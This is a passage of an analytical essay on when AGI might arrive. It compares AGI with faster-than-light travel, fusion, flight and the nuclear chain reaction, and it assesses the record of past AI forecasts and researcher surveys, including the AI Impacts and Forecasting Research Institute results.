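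In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre found a way round the energy barrier. Einstein's general theory of relativity forbids a ship to overtake light in its own neighbourhood, but it does not limit how fast space itself can expand or contract. Alcubierre described a bubble that moves because space contracts in front of it and expands behind it. In units where *c* = 1, his metric, the formula that gives the distances between points in space and time, is

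d*s*² = −d*t*² + (d*x* − *v f*(*r*) d*t*)² + d*y*² + d*z*²

Here *v* is the speed of the bubble, which has no upper limit, and *r* is the distance from its centre. The function *f* is 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside. A ship at the centre feels no acceleration, and its clock runs at the same rate as clocks back home.

Einstein's equations also give the energy density that the bubble requires. In units where the gravitational constant is 1 as well, it is

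−(*v*²/32π) × (*y*² + *z*²)/*r*² × (d*f*/d*r*)²

Nothing after the minus sign can be negative, so the bubble's wall, where *f* changes, must contain negative energy. Ordinary matter has positive energy, though quantum theory allows tiny amounts of negative energy, for instance between two metal plates that almost touch. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford calculated that a bubble large enough for a ship would need negative energy equivalent to about ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. Two years later Chris Van Den Broeck reduced this to the equivalent of a few suns by changing the bubble's shape, but nobody knows how to produce even a gram's worth. Warp bubbles would also bring back the causality problem, since two of them could take a traveller home before departure.

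### Four differences

Known physics nearly rules out faster-than-light travel, but it contains no such barrier to AGI. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that there is a mathematical barrier instead, because producing AGI would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The usual objection is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. This objection is not conclusive, because nobody has proved that every physical process is computable. But the case for impossibility works only if engineers need an adequate model of the mind before they can match what it does, and engineers trained language models to write essays without having equations for how people write them.

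Winfield (2019) made a milder version of this complaint. He wrote that trying to build human-level AI without a general theory of intelligence is like building particle accelerators without the Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles. But Ernest Lawrence had a working cyclotron in 1931, about four decades before physicists completed the Standard Model, and they relied on accelerators to develop it.

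AGI also has an existence proof, an example showing that a thing is physically possible. Human brains do intellectual work on about 20 watts, so some arrangement of matter can do it. Nobody has seen matter or a signal travel faster than light. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, but within months they had traced most of the discrepancy to a loose cable.

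Partial progress towards AGI can at least be measured. AI systems now do many kinds of intellectual work that only people could do twenty years ago, and researchers can count the tasks that remain. There is no similar progress towards faster-than-light travel outside theoretical papers. Spacecraft have become faster, but more speed records of the same kind would not take them past the speed of light. The Parker Solar Probe set a record in December 2024 when it passed the Sun at about 192 kilometres per second, which is 0.06% of the speed of light.

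More money also buys at least some kind of progress in AI, whereas a government with a trillion dollars to spend on faster-than-light travel would not know what to buy. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reports that the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled about every six months, largely because companies nearly tripled their spending on it each year. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in how much models' predictions improve as the models grow and are trained on more data.

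### What the sceptic can reply

The existence of brains proves less about AGI than people sometimes claim. Another poster in the thread where terrific wrote argues that people will eventually build AGI unless brains do something that no machine can copy or humanity destroys itself first, but adds, correctly, that this doesn't show when. Brains also don't show that a machine could do the work as cheaply as HLMI requires. The University of Otago points out that they don't show that anything smarter than people is possible either. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) calls the upper limit on intelligence an open empirical question and says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

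Above all, the existence of the brain does not show that present methods lead to AGI. Alchemists who tried to make gold were attempting something possible, and in 1980 physicists turned a little bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator, at enormous cost. But the alchemists could never have succeeded with furnaces and acids, because chemical reactions don't change an atom's nucleus. Sceptics who think language models are a dead end believe that AI companies are in the alchemists' position.

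Ng made an argument of this sort in the 2015 interview. He said that human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and pointed out that machines trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese texts in the world still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. Machines now translate much better, partly because of new algorithms, as he expected. But they still learn from far more text than any person reads, so if AGI has to learn as efficiently as people do, the difference he noticed still matters.

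A similar objection applies to the evidence of partial progress, since better test scores may not bring AGI closer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. There is no agreed scale for measuring this figure or Mark Chen's 80%. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* accepts that AI is advancing quickly but denies that AGI is near, because its arrival depends on the distance left as well as the speed of progress.

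In the Lemmy thread, one poster cited AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence of reasoning. Another, called terrific, described the result as remarkable but said a test score could not prove an ability to reason, because what matters is the process that produced it. The first poster answered that if reasoning is real, some test must be able to detect it. When pressed for one, terrific suggested a very ill-posed problem but did not say what it would be. A sceptic who specifies such a test in advance makes a claim that evidence could refute, unlike one who dismisses each test after a machine has passed it.

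The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says in the R&D World article that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law, and not properties of the universe. They could therefore stop holding. Even while they hold, they only show that prediction will improve, not how much it must improve before a system can do most people's jobs.

### Fusion, flight and the chain reaction

Technologies that people have since built, or come close to building, make better comparisons for AGI. Of these, controlled nuclear fusion has the longest record of disappointment. Physicists in the 1950s knew that fusing nuclei releases energy, because the Sun runs on it and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would find a way to control this release of energy "within the next two decades".

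Researchers then made much measurable progress. They judge a reactor by multiplying the density of its hot gas, the temperature, and how long the gas holds its heat. The best value of this product rose several thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Seventy-one years after Bhabha's forecast, no power station sells electricity from fusion.

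A lack of money explains some of the delay in fusion. A 1976 United States government plan set out five levels of spending. The highest led to a demonstration reactor in about 1990, and the lowest might never have produced one. Actual budgets later fell below even the lowest level, and nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. Spending on AI has risen instead, so forecasters who turn out to be wrong about AGI are less likely to be able to blame a lack of money. Fusion breaks no law of physics, has an existence proof and has made measurable progress that more money could probably have sped up, but none of this put a limit on how long it would take.

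Unlike faster-than-light travel, powered flight had an existence proof in birds, and by 1903 partial progress was easy to find. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896, and the Wright brothers had glided more than 600 feet in 1902. On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac River at launch. Two days later the *New York Times*, reasoning from how long birds might have taken to evolve wings, suggested that a working flying machine might take "from one million to ten million years". The Wrights made their first powered flight 69 days later, on 17 December.

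The newspaper did not call flight impossible. It reasoned from a very loose comparison with birds and from one public failure, although Wilbur Wright had described the brothers' gliding results to engineers in Chicago that June. Those results were better evidence because they came from people working on the same problem. A forecaster who went by funding, however, would have favored Langley, who had $50,000 from the War Department. The Wrights spent about $1,000 and succeeded because they had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air.

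The chain reaction fits less neatly, because in 1933 nobody knew that it was possible and there was no known example in nature. Chain reactions had occurred in uranium deposits in Gabon about two billion years earlier, but scientists discovered this only in 1972. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Korinek uses this remark to illustrate present uncertainty about AGI.

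Rutherford had a sound reason. Physicists could split nuclei by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. In London, Leo Szilard read a report of the speech. That month, while crossing a street by his own account, he realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could keep a reaction going by itself. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but mistakenly treated them as the only ones. Likewise, a sceptic who showed that language models cannot become AGI would show little about how soon somebody will find another method.

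Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction did not make the date predictable either. He patented it without knowing which element would work, and spent years looking for one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to suggest withdrawing it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were reporting the experiments that revealed uranium could split. The first reactor ran four years later. A forecaster who had measured progress towards a chain reaction between 1933 and 1938 would have found almost none and learned very little about how much time was left.

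These three cases show that the wait can range from ten weeks to more than seventy years, even when everyone agrees that something is possible. Like Yudkowsky's anecdotes, they cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

Faster-than-light travel shows that people can describe a technology clearly and long for it for generations without its being near, so anyone who gives a date for AGI needs evidence about AI itself. But faster-than-light travel is so improbable because of physics, and AGI faces no known obstacle of that kind, so the comparison does not establish that AGI is far away. Fusion is a better comparison for sceptics who expect a long wait, but they would have to show that the problems left in AI are more like those of fusion than those the Wrights still had to solve in October 1903.

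## How past forecasts about AI turned out

AI researchers have been publishing dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. If no present system counts as AGI, the forecasts that gave those dates were all wrong. This record makes forecasters look worse than they are, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that put it too early can be shown to be wrong. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI was three centuries away may have put it far too late, but nothing has shown that yet.

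A list of expired dates can't show whether forecasters as a group tend to be too optimistic, because it includes only forecasts that were too early. Forecasts of smaller achievements, such as winning at poker or writing a school essay, are better evidence because they can turn out too early or too late.

### The famous early forecasts

The best-known failed forecast is by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Simon's deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could do only a small part of people's work in either year.

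Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving and in face-to-face services. People would still do these jobs because machines would be even more useful elsewhere. This softens his forecast about employment, but he still claimed that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", and that claim failed badly. In a 1957 talk, Simon had made a claim that was easier to check: a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took forty.

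Minsky may never have said the words in an even more dramatic quotation. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine feature about a robot in California, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said this and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped to build the robot, said that Darrach had described things he never saw. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

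Minsky was vaguer in his own writing, though still too optimistic. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, meaning sometime in the 1990s. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, so it could be hindsight.

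The statistician I. J. Good gave dates more carefully than either of them, but he was also wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which put the latest date at 2004.

These men did not speak for their whole field. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Sceptics who say that "AI researchers" promised AGI by the 1980s are quoting the most optimistic members of a divided group. Still, fifty years have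 now passed, so the first two groups, well over half of the respondents, were wrong.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

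Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the probability reached 50% if the forecaster gave probabilities. This was reasonable, but it could distort what people meant. Under the midpoint rule, "in about a hundred years" and "within about a hundred years" give dates fifty years apart, though the two speakers may well have meant the same thing.

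The predicted dates varied widely, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common prediction put AI 16 to 25 years away, a range that included 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). They concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts, and that both groups' forecasts resembled the 15 that had already failed.

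The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data recorded how each person had reached the prediction, but not who was an expert. The label "expert authority", given to 62 predictions, apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison, so the similarity between the sides is unsurprising. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post of the same name, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

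Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The cluster is therefore found mostly among people who work on AGI or write about the future. They may have chosen that work because they thought AGI was near, or they may know something that others don't. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and some of the groups are tiny.

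*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, the research group Grace works for, explains a subtler problem with the resemblance to failed forecasts. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AGI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, the ten-year forecasts from all three years have failed, but the twenty-year forecasts have failed only from 1980 and 1990, and the thirty-year forecasts only from 1980. Failed forecasts should therefore look shorter than forecasts in general, even though the forecasters never favoured short dates. If they look the same, recent forecasters must be behaving differently from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

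AI Impacts also compared old and new forecasts, and found that people writing before 2000 and after 2000 put AGI about equally far in the future. The exception was the six forecasts from before 1980, which all gave shorter waits than the later median of thirty years. The similarity is a mild reason to distrust the forecasts, because forecasters who were learning from events might be expected to shorten their estimates as the years passed. The reason is only mild because the expected wait doesn't have to get shorter, as with the twenty-sided die.

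Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes, in time to save them from death. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which cut the collection to 65 predictions by removing duplicates and other doubtful entries, also found no support for the law. If it held, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits, with a thirty-year-old predicting around fifty years and a seventy-year-old perhaps ten. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is effectively zero. These data don't support dismissing short timelines as a wish for immortality.

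The reanalysis did find a different bias. People who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who expects little progress for sixty years has less reason to write an article about it. Published forecasts, including the famous ones from the 1960s, therefore probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

### Thirty-two milestones

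In 2016 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Besides HLMI, they asked about 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each participant received a random subset of the questions, so only some of the 352 answered any one of them (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

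In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the researchers' median forecasts with events up to 2023 and was astonished at how good they were. The researchers had given AI an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay by 2023, and in his judgment it did so that year. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later.

His table doesn't quite match his count. Going by its dates, six milestones did come early and two on time, but eight were late, including five that were still overdue. That suggests the forecasts were slightly optimistic, though he saw no such bias. Most of the overdue tasks involved games or physical skill, such as beating the best players of *Angry Birds*, while most of the early ones involved language or code.

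Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, had scored the same survey a few months earlier. He and Alexander disagreed on only one of the 32 milestones, the history essay, which Levermore marked as not yet achieved. So the prediction that most impressed Alexander was either exactly right or wrong, depending on who graded the essays. Levermore also changed his verdict on two other milestones within days of publishing.

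By his count, AI had reached 10 of the milestones, and the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. He gave them a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything one and a half times sooner.

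These comparisons suggest that the researchers judged the overall pace of progress well, but they are weaker evidence that the researchers knew *which* tasks AI would manage. Someone who gave every milestone the same 30% chance would have scored about 0.215, nearly as well as the experts, though they would have had to guess in advance that AI would reach about a third of the list. Levermore's method also rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which probably made their score a little worse.

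Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, asking mostly different researchers the same questions with the same wording. This time, according to Alexander, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came late.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
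| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Some of these errors concerned milestones that AI had already reached. A program called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet three years later the researchers expected such a program in 2027. They may have assumed that no survey would ask about something that had already happened. To check this, Alexander looked at milestones reached after the survey closed. ChatGPT appeared about three months later and, in the opinion of his judges, reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten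 years.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by turning a task's difficulty into a number of years. If a task sounds hard but manageable, they say about six years, whatever the date. In 2016 this habit produced the answer 2022, which happened to be right, but in 2022 it produced 2028, which was wrong. The survey answers partly fit his idea. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if forecasters had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept giving the same date.

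If he is right, the good result of 2016 owed a lot to luck, and there is no reason to expect the same population of experts to do as well next time. They were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks, since the order they expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

The largest forecasting error probably became apparent after both graders had finished. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that an AI system has produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. The 2066 forecast now looks decades too late, although one proof of an old conjecture may not meet the milestone, which also required the machine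 to come up with the theorems.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The 2022 tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters failed to agree about extinction also included questions that have since been settled. One was whether an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters, whom the organisers had chosen for their excellent records on short-range questions, gave this a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had reached that score by solving five of the six problems.

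The result favours the experts, who had thought a gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had, though one result can't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. Both groups had considered it very unlikely. People with a good record of forecasting elections and wars evidently still underestimated progress in AI, and so did people who knew the field, though their knowledge helped somewhat.

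Sceptics' claims about the limits of AI have been no more accurate than the optimists' forecasts of the 1960s. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

In March 2023 Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence on the models of the time, which explained it correctly. Gary Marcus had published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Williams, who is sceptical that AI will transform the world within a few years, thinks responsible sceptics should avoid both kinds of claim.

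As with Simon and Minsky, the exact wording matters. Chomsky and his colleagues wrote "may well", which no single correct answer can refute. Marcus gave no date and didn't say how to tell whether AI had hit a wall, and some faults he complained of, such as confidently stating falsehoods, outlasted his essay. A strict grader would mark neither forecast as a clear miss, but neither counts as a success, and anyone who relied on them would have greatly underestimated what AI would be doing by 2025.

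The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus has a better claim to have been right. In the 1960s he attacked the optimism of Simon and others, arguing that people don't think by following explicit rules and that programs built from such rules would soon stop making progress. His critics enjoyed pointing out that a chess program beat him in 1967, after he had mocked how badly such programs played. But he did well on the larger question, because by the mid-1970s AI researchers had largely given up hope of general intelligence in the near future. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses his criticism as one of its five case studies. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time but admits that he can't be sure, and hindsight makes it easier to pick the right critic.

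Short-range forecasts have also erred towards optimism. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who then worked at both the University of Toronto and Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Programs have become good at reading many kinds of scan, so Hinton was less wrong about ability than about jobs, much as with Simon.

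### Scenarios and their graders

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who was not yet working for OpenAI, published a forecast in the form of a story, describing year by year how AI might develop up to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted a craze for chatbots, as well as models that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. According to Williams, the scenario has held up surprisingly well. Not all of it was right, though. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but a program from Meta was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

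Kokotajlo's scenario is impressive, but it is hard to say how impressive. It contains dozens of claims, most without probabilities, and a reader who knows what happened will find the hits easier to recognise. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and hardly anyone goes back to grade the ones who were wrong. But Kokotajlo published detailed predictions when the median researcher in Grace's surveys still expected slow progress on language, and that should count for something when he makes another forecast.

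In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. The group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the things it could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. It then revised that figure to "more like 75%".

A pace of 65% means that twelve months of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. In the scenario, an AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If everything ran at 65% of the predicted speed, that would happen around March 2028, and at 75%, around November 2027. These dates are rough because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so an early delay might grow or shrink later.

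The authors graded themselves and chose which measures to include and how to average them, though they did publish a result that showed they had been too optimistic. The larger limitation is that their predictions for 2025 were ordinary compared with those for later years. A reader could accept every prediction for 2025 and still reject the later ones, so even a perfect grade would have been little evidence about whether machines will surpass people by the end of the decade.

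Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, assigned probabilities to possible AI developments in 2017 and graded himself in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). His Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than chance. He did best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that some topic was "hot".

### Looking decades ahead

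Forecasts about technology in general show a similar pattern. Shannon Fye and colleagues graded several hundred of them in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Forecasts based on numbers beat forecasts based on opinion, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. Experts were fairly good at predicting whether something would happen, but numerical methods were better at predicting when. The forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too late as too early, which counts against the common view that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic.

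In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. Fewer than half had arrived in time, but for computers and communications the figure was about 80%. Albright credited the steady fall in the cost of computing, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This gives some support to optimism about AI, but the successes in computing were things like pocket phones and home computers, and engineers in 1967 could already see roughly how to build them.

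There is little other evidence of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, searched widely for systematic studies of prominent futurists' accuracy and mainly found that their records are hard to judge, because old predictions tend to be vague and few include a probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts and found that accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

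Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, and found none either way. There are reasons to expect that they often won't. In the research that Armstrong and Sotala review, the main condition for experts to perform well is quick feedback on a task they repeat many times. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores can get that feedback, but nobody has yet learned how close their predicted date for AGI was. A good record on benchmarks also comes mostly from predicting what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", the results of steady work and money, and it may not carry over if AGI needs radically new ideas.

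In recent years, forecasters have mostly expected AI progress to come later than it did, at least in mathematics and language. How far to correct AGI forecasts for this error depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means doing most economically valuable work, the tasks AI learned sooner than expected make up a good part of that work, and forecasters who misjudged them have probably put AGI too late as well. If AGI means doing every task, it also includes doing laundry, which the researchers of 2016 were too optimistic about.

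Short-range forecasting records are also more useful for judging some AGI forecasts than others. People have shown a little skill at forecasting two or three years ahead, and if a claim that AGI is that close is wrong, everyone will know soon. A forecast of AGI in thirty years is far outside that range, and the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

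## What surveys and forecasting platforms say

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against the outcome, but there are other signs of whether forecasters know something. People who know how far London is from Paris will give the same distance in miles as in kilometres, roughly agree with each other, and not change their answer next month without a reason. Researchers have now asked about AGI often enough, and in enough different ways, to look for the same signs.

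### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the group led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each time, it wrote to every author it could reach from leading publication venues, using two venues in 2016 and 2022 and six since 2023. It published the results of the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

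| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The most recent figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. It reports that AI Impacts got 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they reflect what researchers thought before most of today's systems existed.

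A response rate of 10% could bias the results, since people with strong views may be keener to reply. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts tries to limit this by paying respondents, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". That year, 15% of the people it contacted took part, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

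AI Impacts fits a smooth curve of rising probability through three points from each respondent, then averages everyone's curves. The headline year is the one in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the headline year is 2047, although two of the five think HLMI by then is very likely and two think it is very unlikely.

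Real respondents are about as scattered as these imaginary ones. *2022 AI expert survey results* plots the individual curves, and for almost any year and probability, at least one researcher gave roughly that combination. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends reporting a range instead of a median. In its analysis of the 2023 answers, researchers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This range describes the researchers' answers much better than the single year 2047 does.

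### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

AI Impacts divides its respondents at random and words the question differently for each group. Some respondents name the year by which HLMI will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. Others give the probability that it will exist by fixed dates, such as ten or twenty years ahead. People given fixed dates consistently imply a later arrival, though both methods would produce the same curve if respondents had settled views. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in framing shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

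The 2016 survey shows how the form of a question can affect the published date. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), people who were asked for years gave a median of 100 years until a 50% chance of full automation. The curve that combined their answers with those of people who gave probabilities reached 50% only after about 120 years.

Changing the event that researchers are asked about affects their forecasts far more. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every *task*, while full automation of labour requires machines to beat them at every *occupation*. Because occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but in 2023 the researchers put it 69 years later.

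In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected machines to be better than people at everything without changing the list of human jobs for generations, even with machines doing the AI research too. Probably few people believe this. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the gap between the task and occupation forecasts also can't come from asking optimists about tasks and pessimists about occupations.

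Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Some may have ignored the instruction, because "full automation of labour" sounds like it describes an economy in which nobody works.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they don't know what causes the gap, but note two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, people answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. The second difference looks important, because it is easier to agree that a machine will one day do any "task" when one hasn't just pictured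 a surgeon's work.

Most respondents evidently work out a date on the spot rather than report one they already had in mind, and the wording of the question shifts their answers by decades. Grace herself says in the *FAQ* that the forecasts are rough estimates and that there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

The wording of the questions affects the forecast dates more than the direction in which they have moved. Between 2022 and 2024, the researchers' forecast for HLMI moved 17 years earlier, and their forecast for full automation moved 66 years earlier. Most of the change in the HLMI forecast came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider choice of venues in 2023 may have contributed, but it can't explain why the forecast moved earlier again in 2024.

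A sensible forecaster would make a large revision after surprising news. Repeated revisions in the same direction are more suspicious, because researchers who expect to give AGI by 2040 a higher probability next year should raise it now. The HLMI date has moved earlier three times out of three, which suggests that researchers react too slowly to progress. But this evidence is weak, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four.

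### A panel that answers repeatedly

AI Impacts mostly hears from different people in each survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, instead questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

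The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

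The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

Newspapers tend to leave out the assumption that AGI will arrive this century, which makes it sound closer than the experts said. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and the chance of it coming by 2050 under that assumption is 50%, then the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person.

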